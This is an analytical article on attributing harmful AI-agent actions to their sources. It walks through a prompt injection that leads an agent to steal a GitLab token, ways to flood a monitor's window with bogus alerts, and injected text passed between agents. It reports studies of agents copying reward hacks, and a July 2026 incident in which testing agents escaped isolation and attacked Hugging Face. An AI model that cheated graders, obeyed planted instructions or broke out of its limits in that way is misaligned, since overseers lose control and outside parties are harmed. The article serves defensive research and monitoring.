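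4. Compare the reasoning with the tool calls. If the agent says the style guide requires a token but uses a name and address from the issue, its explanation doesn't match its actions. If it creates a token without mentioning one, replacing sentences may miss the cause, and the investigator should test the outside texts instead.
5. Repeat the test on the strongest candidate with new continuations. If the theft rate rises gradually over many sentences, report that whole stretch instead of choosing one decisive step.

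## What long runs do to these methods

The GitLab theft takes seven steps, and an investigator could read its whole log in a few minutes. Agents now take on much longer work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. An agent that spends a day programming can easily collect thousands of tool results.

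Suppose the user asks the GitLab agent to clear the project's whole backlog instead of adding one thumbs-up. The agent reads issues, fixes bugs and runs tests for hours. It reads the hidden instruction at event 40 and sends the token to the stranger at event 1,900.

### More inputs produce more chance matches

Suppose a method has a 1% chance of wrongly matching any one harmless input to the theft. With n harmless inputs, the expected number of false links is n × 0.01, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

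| Harmless inputs before the theft | Expected false links | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes that matches are independent, which is rarely true of an agent's run. The agent may open the same page ten times or read ten issues written from one template, in which case either all ten match or none do. If the 2,000 inputs consist of 200 such groups, the expected number of false links is still 20, but they come in batches of ten, and there is a 13% chance of none. Merging each group before looking for links would leave 200 candidates and about two false links.

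The number of false links grows faster for a monitor that compares every pair of events. Twenty events form 190 pairs, and 2,000 events form almost two million. At the same 1% rate, the expected number of false links rises from about two to about 20,000.

To keep the expected number of false links at 0.2 with 2,000 inputs, the error rate would have to fall to 0.01%. The token's fingerprint and the stranger's address are that reliable as evidence. They will almost never match an unrelated text, so they are as useful in a long run as in a short one. A shared topic is much weaker evidence, because a project's issues mention deploy tokens all the time. Raising the threshold for topic matches would remove most of the false links, but it could also remove the true link.

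### Short windows miss slow attacks

A simpler way to limit the candidates is to use a time window, which includes only events shortly before the harmful action, say the last 50. This keeps the expected number of false links at 0.5 however long the run is, but it misses the hidden instruction, which came 1,860 events before the theft. A window of 2,000 events includes the instruction, but also about 19 false links.

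The stranger could cause the delay deliberately by writing the instruction so that it applies only once all the tests pass. *An Efficient and Unified Approach to Correlating, Hypothesizing, and Predicting Intrusion Alerts* (Wang, Liu and Jajodia, 2005), a network security paper, describes two ways to defeat a window that holds the last k alerts. The attacker can wait until k other alerts have arrived before taking the next step, or save time by launching bogus attacks between the real steps to fill the window. A script could produce the bogus attacks in a plausible order, which would make the system spend time reconstructing attacks that never happened. Someone attacking the GitLab agent could do much the same by filing a few hundred issues that set off the text scanner.

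Network monitors use windows because they have limited memory. With an index of past alerts in memory, a computer can process 65,000 alerts in under a second, but the index grows with every alert. The three researchers' solution, the queue graph, keeps only the latest alert of each type. Starting from an attack graph, it handles each new alert in three steps:

1. It finds the exploit that matches the alert.
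2. For each exploit that could prepare for this one, it looks up the latest alert and links it to the new alert.
3. It stores the new alert as the latest for its own exploit, replacing the previous one.

Suppose an attacker tries one exploit three times and then moves on to the next step. The method links only the third attempt to that step. The first two attempts were of the same type and also came before the step, so they could have prepared for it too. Anyone who still has the alerts from those attempts can work out the missing links.

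The memory needed grows with the square of the number of exploits, so with 100 exploits there are at most 10,000 links to store. The time to process each alert grows in proportion to the number of exploits. Neither depends on how many alerts have arrived, and the method can join two alerts that are months apart.

Dropping older alerts from memory does little harm if alerts of one type are interchangeable. On a network they mostly are, because they involve the same weakness and the same machines. Outside addresses are an exception, and the method treats them all alike because attackers can fake them. Wang, Liu and Jajodia acknowledge that this can merge the work of two attackers who use similar methods at the same time.

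Texts that an agent reads are much less alike. The type "outside text contains an instruction" would cover both the hidden instruction and the style guide. If the agent opens the style guide later, it replaces the hidden instruction in memory, and the recorded link to the token is false. The link from the hidden instruction is still implied, but so is a link from every other text of that type. A separate queue for each author would help, although 10,000 authors could require up to 100 million links.

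The queue graph also doesn't reduce chance matches. It removes the limit on how far back a link can reach and relies on the attack graph to exclude unrelated alerts, but an agent's attack graph can seldom exclude them.

### One untrusted page affects every later label

In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything made from it, so no one has to guess which events belong together. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and a language model's output is untrusted if anything in its context window is. The rule has to be this strict because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the window the model used.

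The GitLab agent's context window therefore becomes untrusted as soon as the agent opens an outsider's issue. Everything the agent writes afterward is also untrusted, including the call that adds the thumbs-up. A policy that allows only trusted actions blocks the thumbs-up along with the theft.

A more detailed label can list everyone who might have contributed to a piece of data. When the agent combines two texts, the new label includes everyone on either list, so the list never gets shorter. By event 1,900 it could name hundreds of people as possible sources of the theft, which is the agent's version of dependency explosion. Confidentiality labels list who may read something, and combining two of them keeps only the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. After the agent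 has used enough documents, there may be nobody left it can send its work to.

Costa and colleagues mention a less strict approach, in which software identifies which messages influenced the model's answer and has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages. This resembles the tests that remove an input, and repeating it for thousands of steps could take just as much computation.

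### Keeping untrusted text out of the window

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, tries to keep untrusted text out of the agent's context window. When a tool returns something with a lower label than the window, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass that name to another tool, and software fills in the content. For example, the agent can send an email's text to a colleague without reading the email.

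If the task requires understanding the text, the agent can ask a separate language model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. The agent can also limit the answer to yes or no. A policy may treat a yes-or-no answer as safe enough to act on, because an attacker who controls it controls only one bit.

With FIDES, the agent can add its thumbs-up using the issue's number, without reading the hidden instruction. This also makes a later investigation easier, because if the issue's text stayed in a variable until the end of the run, it can't have affected which tools the agent used, and the investigator can rule it out.

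The administrator's task is harder because the agent has to find out what the hosting company wants. It could ask the separate model whether the issue reports an expired token, and create a new one if so. A stranger could then cause the agent to create a token by filing a false report, but couldn't control where it went if the administrator supplied the address. The labels on the data would not show the stranger's influence. FIDES limits direct flows of data, but the agent's choice of tool can still carry some information.

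The tests used AgentDojo's simulated tasks without any attack, with GPT-4o as the agent. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, and the last column is a simple average:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
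| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The checks stopped every attack in the suite for both agents. FIDES completed some of the tasks that the ordinary agent lost to the checks, but it still averaged 34 points below an agent with no checks. Fewer tasks were lost with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the remaining failures were by design, such as banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

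Hiding text can also lead the agent to act on too little information. One AgentDojo task was to change the user's password if a transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for, and the benchmark scored this as a success.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the two more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads anything else (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A second model, without tools, handles untrusted text while the program runs. Software tracks where each value came from and checks it before every tool call. Untrusted text can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one.

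Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Using CaMeL for every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

A plan that has to be complete before the agent reads anything works poorly in long runs. For example, an agent can't know which file to repair until it has seen which test fails. Sequeira and colleagues cite an AgentDyn test suite result in which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks, where the plan has to change along the way. FIDES is more flexible because its agent chooses one step at a time, but every text it has to read makes the window untrusted again.

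### Summaries, memory and messages

A long run also rarely fits in one context window. The agent summarises old text, saves notes for later sessions and hands work to other agents. Each of these steps can preserve the agent's plan in new words but lose the record of where the plan came from.

When the window is nearly full, the scaffolding usually has the model summarise the older text and then deletes that text. Suppose this happens at event 900, and the summary includes the line "still to do: create token sync-bot and send it to the dashboard". At event 1,900, the hidden instruction is no longer in the window. A trace back from the theft reaches the summary, where it either stops or leads to all 900 earlier events.

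The summary therefore needs to keep the identifier and author of each text it replaced. Identifiers for each line are better than one list for the whole summary, but if the model supplies them, they are unverified. The log should also contain the exact context window the model summarized.

With that window, an investigator can divide the removal test into two shorter ones. With invented numbers, suppose the plan to send a token appears in 90% of new summaries when the hidden instruction is present and in none when it is absent. Reruns that start from a summary with the plan end in theft 80% of the time, compared with 5% for a summary without it. The theft rate with the instruction is then

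0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

and the rate without it is 0.05. This avoids replaying 1,860 events each time. It works only if the summary was the instruction's sole route to the theft. If the agent had also saved the plan in a file, the investigator would have to restore a version of that file for each case.

An agent may read the issue in one session, save a memory note that "this project sends its tokens to the dashboard", and retrieve it weeks later in a different user's session. Experiments on stored-memory attacks, including Leong's tests, generally plant a false fact first, and the harmful action follows once an agent recalls it. The second session's log contains only the retrieval, so the note has to include its untrusted label and the identifiers of its source and of the run and event that created it. Otherwise the agent will treat the stranger's claim as its own knowledge.

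An agent can treat untrusted text as an instruction when another agent passes it on in a message. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL and working as designed. The user asked them to summarize some job applications and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applications from a database, where someone had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treats such messages as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added the email to its plan.

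Their solution divides each message into an instruction and a set of variables. Software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so that data has to go in the variables, which keep their labels. In tests on 949 attack cases for each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the new messages. Every attack that got past CaMeL on the individual agents had crossed between them in this way. The new messages lowered performance on the 112 delegated tasks by a further 3.2 points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models, so keeping the labels does little extra harm to performance once the agents use CaMeL. However, the attacks weren't adapted to the defence, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection.

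This is what has to survive at each point:

| Where the trail can break | What usually survives | What the record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of old context | The plan, in new words | Identifiers and authors of the replaced texts, and a copy of the window |
| Memory note | The text of the note | The run and event that wrote it, its version, its sources and its label |
| Message to another agent | The request | The sender's run and event, and the source and label of each value |

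Traces are less likely to be complete in long runs. If each passage keeps the right identifiers 90% of the time, a trace through five passages is complete 59% of the time, and a trace through twenty only 12%. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed agent records, list memory and groups of agents among the open problems and found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete chain. Even a complete chain would show only that an earlier input could have reached the later action, not that the action depended on it.

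### An influence that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from each other without any instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

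In teams, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This doesn't establish that seeing a cheat caused the agents to cheat, because some problems may be easier to cheat on. On those problems, an agent would be more likely to see a cheat, but also more likely to cheat even if it hadn't seen one.

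Vaid dealt with this by planting the record and choosing what each group of agents would see. The groups worked on the same problems, so a difference between them is good evidence that the cheat had an effect. In one of these experiments, each group had 78 agents:

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | With one accepted cheat | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
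| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. An investigator who follows only successful actions would miss this influence. Tracing copied text might miss it too, because in the first experiment every agent who cheated wrote its own code.

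Further experiments tested whether the effect lasts. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, that seven-point difference could easily be chance. The notes linked the two agents but passed on little of the effect, so an investigator shouldn't assume that what influenced one agent also influenced the next one to read its notes.

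In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 others always submitted honest code, and the rest chose for themselves whether to cheat. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one. Most of the cheating neighbours were not planted, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in live teams. The task clearly mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

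### From many agents to one

These experiments show that seeing a cheat makes a group of agents more likely to cheat, but they can't show whether any particular agent cheated because it saw one. If 100 GPT-5.6 Luna agents see one accepted cheat, about 96 of them cheat, and about 44 of the 100 would have cheated without seeing it. At most 44 of the 96 cheaters would therefore have cheated anyway, so at least 52 cheated because of what they saw. Only four agents stayed honest, so at least 40 of the 44 who would have cheated anyway are among the 96, which leaves at most 56 who cheated because of what they saw. Ignoring sampling error, that is between 54% and 58% of the cheaters.

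The answer also depends on what the comparison leaves out. The same model cheated 7% of the time when working alone on similar problems. Much of the rise to 44% seems to come from a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. If an agent cheated after reading both the sentence and a teammate's code, either or both may have led it to cheat.

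If a company finds that instructions hidden in issues raise the rate of token theft from 1% to 10% across thousands of runs, it has a strong reason to filter issues. But it can't tell from those rates why one agent sent a token at event 1,900. To find out, an investigator has to restore that agent's own run, including its summaries, notes and messages, and rerun it with and without the suspected text.

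## How often the links are false

A monitor can correctly flag an attack but name the wrong text as its source. Suppose a company tests a monitor on 100 copies of the GitLab theft, each with the hidden instruction, the colleague's comment and the style guide. The monitor flags 95 of the runs. It correctly names the hidden instruction as the source in 60 of them, but wrongly names the style guide in 25 and the comment in 10. More than a third of the flagged runs therefore have a false link, and someone who acted on those links would rewrite a harmless style guide or accuse an innocent colleague.

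A detection rate can't show this. Five other measures can, though each has its own blind spot:

| Measure | Formula | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Correctly linked alerts ÷ all truly related alerts | Harmless alerts added to the chain |
| Soundness | Correctly linked alerts ÷ all linked alerts | Related alerts that the method missed |
| False links per run | False links ÷ all runs examined | A method that hardly links anything |
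| Source accuracy | Attack runs with the true source named ÷ all attack runs | Mistakes in the middle of the chain |
| Whole chains recovered | Attack runs with every true link and no false one ÷ all attack runs | False links in runs without an attack |

In the invented test, source accuracy is 60%, but completeness and soundness could still be high. Suppose an attack causes ten alerts, and a method links nine of them correctly but identifies an alert about the style guide as the source instead of the hidden instruction. Completeness and soundness are then both 90%.

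### Scores on the DARPA 2000 attacks

Cui measured the completeness and soundness of the method that matches consequences to prerequisites, using two attacks that DARPA staged in 2000. Each was recorded both inside the network and in its outer zone. In both attacks, the attacker broke into computers through Sadmind, installed flooding software and used it to overwhelm a server elsewhere. In the subtler attack, the attacker broke into one computer first and spread from there.

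| | Simpler attack, outer zone | Simpler attack, inside | Subtler attack, outer zone | Subtler attack, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly related alerts | 57 | 44 | 8 | 18 |
| Linked alerts | 57 | 44 | 5 | 13 |
| Correctly linked alerts | 54 | 41 | 5 | 12 |
| Completeness | 94.7% | 93.2% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Soundness | 94.7% | 93.2% | 100% | 92.3% |
| False alerts among all alerts | 93.6% of 891 | 95.2% of 922 | 98.6% of 425 | 96.7% of 489 |
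| False alerts among linked alerts | 5.3% of 57 | 6.8% of 44 | 40% of 5 | 23.1% of 13 |
| Attack actions detected, all alerts → linked alerts | 51 → 50 of 89 | 37 → 36 of 60 | 4 → 3 of 7 | 12 → 10 of 15 |

Discarding the unlinked alerts removed most of the false ones and lost only one or two detected actions per recording. This helps someone facing 900 alerts, although Cui warns that some discarded alerts may be real.

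The link scores are harder to interpret because completeness counts only the alerts that were raised. In the outer zone, the intrusion detector missed 38 of the simpler attack's 89 actions, but those misses don't lower the completeness score of 94.7%.

Soundness depends on what counts as a correct link. Cui counted a harmless alert as correctly linked if it belonged to related activity, such as certain email commands, so soundness in the smallest recording was 100% even though two of the five linked alerts were false alarms.

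Both measures also count alerts rather than the links between them. In the graph of the simpler attack from inside the network, six alerts about the flooding software are linked to the final flood. Cui notes that only two of them led to it directly, while the other four came from helper programs registering with their controller. So four of the six links into the last step were false, and an investigator working backwards from the harm would reach them among the first. Soundness was still 93.2% because all six alerts belonged to the attack.

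Some false links also looked plausible. The method linked two false alerts about an email attack to the remote commands that followed, because a real attacker could have used such an attack to gain access.

Cui also tried the method on alerts from a hacking contest. It linked 15% of the 65,054 alerts, and the largest graph had 2,940 alerts and 25,321 links. Cui couldn't calculate soundness for the contest because the data didn't identify the real sequences of attacks.

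### Scoring pairs of alerts

Qin and Lee came closer to counting links by scoring pairs of alerts. Their true positive rate is the share of real links that their method finds. Their false positive rate is the share of reported links that are wrong, whereas the term usually means the share of harmless cases that a detector flags.

The Granger test alone found 95.06% of the real links, and 12.6% of the links it reported were false. Combining it with a method based on known prerequisites and consequences raised the share of real links found to 97.53% and lowered the share of reported links that were false to 6.89%. The gain may be only two real links, since 77 and 79 out of 81 would give 95.06% and 97.53%.

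These rates apply to alerts that had already been heavily filtered. In one part of the simulated network, Qin and Lee started with 370 groups of alerts, removed 255 as background, and searched for the causes of only the 15 they ranked as most important. They acknowledge that real attacks would be subtler and real data noisier.

### Why small, scripted tests flatter a method

A few alerts can change a score a lot. In the smallest recording, Cui's method missed three related alerts, all from telnet, an old program for logging in remotely. Each telnet login triggered three alerts, so a single login could account for the whole drop in completeness from 100% to 62.5%. Duplicates can also raise the score when a method links them correctly, because Cui counted each copy as another success.

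In *An Effective Attack Scenario Construction Model* (2021), Alhaj, Siraj and colleagues still used the DARPA 2000 recordings, along with a dataset from 2012, and the same two measures. Their scores ranged from 80% to 100%. One reconstructed attack had five alerts and a completeness of 80%. If that means four successes out of five, a 95% interval runs from about 38% to 96%. For another attacked computer, they found no description of the attack to compare their graph with.

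DARPA's later datasets are much larger, but that didn't solve the problem. Recent papers had reported near-perfect results for systems that look for attacks in provenance graphs. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading systems of this kind, concluded that they aren't ready for practical use, and listed nine shortcomings. For example, some systems learned from the test data, some papers tuned their own system but not its competitors, and results varied widely between runs with identical settings.

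Velox, a simple neural network, matched the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets. It uses only the text that describes the two ends of each event, such as file paths, commands and network addresses. If this text alone is enough to do well on a dataset, a high score there doesn't show that a more complicated system has traced the attack through the graph.

Another problem was that the labels were too broad. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes three common shortcuts, in which researchers marked as malicious everything within two links of a known malicious item, everything in the same batch of events, or everything that descended from the attack's source. These labels covered thousands of items, but a manual check found that only 41 to 123 were malicious. If a detector reported 1,000 items, of which 50 were malicious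 and the rest were close neighbours, its precision would be 100% under the loose labels and 5% under the careful ones.

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested a simple list check that flags any program whose name or path didn't appear in the training data. It had the best F1 on all four main datasets. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

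Their results also show that a system can detect an attack without tracing much of it. On one dataset, Velox had a precision of 0.883 at its chosen threshold but an F1 of 0.007, so it recovered less than 1% of the attack's processes. Its mostly correct alerts would be a reasonable start for an investigation, but the investigator would have to find almost all of the attack some other way.

Scripted background activity is also too regular. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each process's activity was missing from earlier logs. In a DARPA dataset, more than 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar activity. On a real computer, only about 65% did, and about a fifth had no familiar activity. When users' habits changed often, three of the five detectors tested had false positive rates above 23%, with no attack present.

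An agent constantly reads new pages and writes new commands, so its normal work is probably more like the activity on the real computer than like the DARPA data.

### When real attacks are rare

A low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Roden (2019) summarises it in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* and repeats Axelsson's example of a study in which about one log entry in 100,000 showed an attack.

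Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs, 10 of which contain an attack. Its monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. It then raises 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms on average and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The base rate, meaning how common attacks are among all runs, changes this share enormously even when the monitor stays the same:

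| Attacks per 100,000 runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

The last row is like a benchmark in which half the runs are attacks. A paper could accurately report that 99% of its monitor's alarms were real on such a benchmark, even though fewer than 1% might be real when a company uses it. For half the alarms to be real when 10 in 100,000 runs are attacks, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 clean runs.

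Xiao and colleagues saw the same effect within a single test, on a Windows computer they had set up for it. Kairos, one of the detectors, found 42 of 44 malicious items but also flagged 2,821 harmless ones, so only 1.5% of the items it flagged belonged to the attack.

The company can reduce false alarms by rerunning each flagged run without the suspected text. If this second test also keeps 95% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms, about 9 real attacks and 10 false alarms remain, assuming the two tests make unrelated mistakes. But both tests could be wrong about the administrator's request to replace an expired token, because the agent does depend on the hosting company's issue.

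Even a real alarm can come with a wrong chain. The seven steps of the GitLab theft have six links between them. If a method gets each link right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right with probability

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About 7 of the 9.5 attacks that the monitor catches would then have a fully correct chain. For 95% of chains to be fully correct, each link would have to be correct about 99.1% of the time.

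Mistakes often aren't independent, since one bad summary can make several links wrong at once. If each link is right 95% of the time, between 70% and 95% of six-link chains are fully correct, depending on how the mistakes are distributed. The share is 70% if no chain has more than one mistake, and 95% if every chain with a mistake has all six links wrong.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

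*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports a 2019 experiment on how people cope with false alarms. Participants used Cry Wolf, a simulated alarm system, to decide which of 50 alarms to pass on to a senior analyst. Each alarm was about logins from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Some were signs of a stolen account, while others had an innocent explanation, such as software that hides a user's location.

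The analysis covered 51 people, mostly students with little security experience. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other:

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Share of correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for all alarms (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

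The difference in real alarms passed on was not statistically significant. Most of the fall from 80% to 33% comes from the change in the mix of alarms rather than from worse judgement. Someone who passes on 80% of real alarms and 25% of false ones would score 76% with the first mix and 34% with the second. The shares of correct decisions were also nearly equal, which supports this explanation.

The extra time is also uncertain evidence. The paper reports random assignment, but Roden's thesis on the experiment says a mistake put all 20 students from one session into the group with 50% false alarms. Volunteers from outside the classes, who tended to take longer, were mostly in the other group. The thesis also gives the other group's false alarm rate as 96%, with two real alarms instead of the paper's seven. Neither document explains the difference. The table uses the later paper's figures.

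Both versions had a smaller share of false alarms than the base-rate example, where 99% of alarms are false. The 2023 paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people missed more malicious emails when only 1% of emails were malicious. Reviewing alarms also takes time. Participants in the group with more false alarms averaged 21.4 seconds per alarm. At that speed, reading the example's 1,009 alarms would take six hours. An agent's log would take longer to read than a six-line table, and at ten minutes per alarm, the review would take 168 hours.

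### What agent papers measure

The systems for agents described earlier report many figures, but few of them concern the accuracy of a link:

| System | One reported result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 17.3% error on misaligned WorkBench runs | Whether it recognised a wrong action | Whether it found the right source |
| AttriGuard | No successful standard attacks on Gemini in AgentDojo | Whether harm got through | Which text was responsible |
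| CausalTrace | "High" edge recall, with no number in the abstract | The share of true causal links found | The share of reported links that are false |
| DeFA | Right step in 52.7% of Who&When failures | Whether it found the agent's mistake | Whether an outside text led to it |
| AttnTrace | Precision of 0.95 on HotpotQA | The share of reported passages that were responsible | How it performs on long runs with tool calls |

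AttnTrace's figure is the closest to a false-link rate, since it means one in twenty reported passages was not responsible. But that test involved answering questions from documents, and every case had a responsible passage to find. None of the five results gives the number of false links per agent run.

The lack of a false-link rate matters most for CausalTrace, because Mothukuri and Parizi say it can separate attacks that depend on an injection from harmless work that looks similar. Measuring the false-link rate on such harmless work would test that claim directly.

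### Measuring the rate on one's own agents

A company can measure its own rate, because it can plant the causes and so knows the right answers. For the GitLab agent, the test could go like this:

1. Plant hidden instructions in issues, comments and linked pages, on a copy of GitLab that creates only fake tokens. Vary the wording, the author and the number of steps before the harm. Rerun each successful attack several times without the instruction, and count the instruction as the cause only if the theft becomes much rarer.
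2. Add clean runs with the same steps, such as the administrator's request to replace an expired token. Include the colleague's comment and the style guide as well. Some runs should contain a planted instruction that the agent ignores, and others a harmful mistake of the agent's own, so that the correct answer is sometimes that no outside text was responsible.
3. Label the exact source passage and every link, as well as whether harm occurred. If two issues carry the same instruction, the label should list both. Guerra and colleagues leave out processes whose connection to the attack is uncertain, which is sensible here too if the results state how many items this removes.
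4. Choose the monitor's settings on separate runs. Then show the results at several thresholds, because one setting can mislead. When Guerra and colleagues lowered the threshold of their own detector by 40% on one dataset, its F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.62. Compare the monitor with a simple rule too, such as always naming the last outside text before the harm.
5. Calculate all five measures, and split them by the length of the run and by the distance between the source and the harm. If source accuracy is 95% in 200 short runs and 50% in 100 long ones, the overall figure of 80% describes neither.
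6. Give an interval with every rate, and treat the run as the unit, because links within one run tend to be right or wrong together. If the monitor names the right source in 40 of 50 attacks, a 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%.
7. Recalculate the share of real alarms for the base rate expected in normal use. The test will contain far more attacks than ordinary work does.

Clean runs are likely to be the largest expense. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n clean runs, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1%, or up to 100 false alarms in 100,000 runs, compared with 9.5 correct ones. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs with no false alarms.

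Recorded runs from normal work can supply most of that number, but they may contain attacks that nobody has noticed, so someone has to check every flagged run before counting it as a false alarm.

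## Tracing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack another company. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret text. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without open internet access, but about 1,200 of them shared an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, which lasted from July 11 to July 13.

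OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own the same day. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and the reasons they gave. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the secret texts without using the flaws. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check their methods, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about that scorer.

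### From the first alert to the match

On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep (a search for open connections) inside its research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a shared internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

Heavy agent traffic made the same service fail late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to signs that someone had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents started a new message board on July 8.

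Hugging Face cut off the attackers on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected to the shared service. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37, but they still saw no connection to Hugging Face.

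OpenAI's connection to the attack emerged on July 20, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its own role by asking for credentials to be revoked.

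The shared credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could have found them too. An unrelated attacker is much less likely to have also used the same storage account and an OpenAI server. Like the token's fingerprint in the GitLab theft, these details strongly linked the two investigations, but they couldn't show why the agents had attacked.

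### What OpenAI could have linked earlier

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. To judge how early, it helps to separate what the company knew on each date from what it learned afterwards:

| Date | What OpenAI knew | Link it could have drawn | What it learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | ExploitGym agents were using a shared service as a message board | An internal team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26 | Agents had gained administrator rights over the service on June 26 |
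| July 5 | Someone had taken over the same service | The June 27 alert concerned the same service and the same test | Agents would build a new board and attack another company |
| July 16 | An AI system had broken into Hugging Face | None, without searching the rebuilt service for mentions of Hugging Face | Agents had posted Hugging Face credentials there on July 10 |
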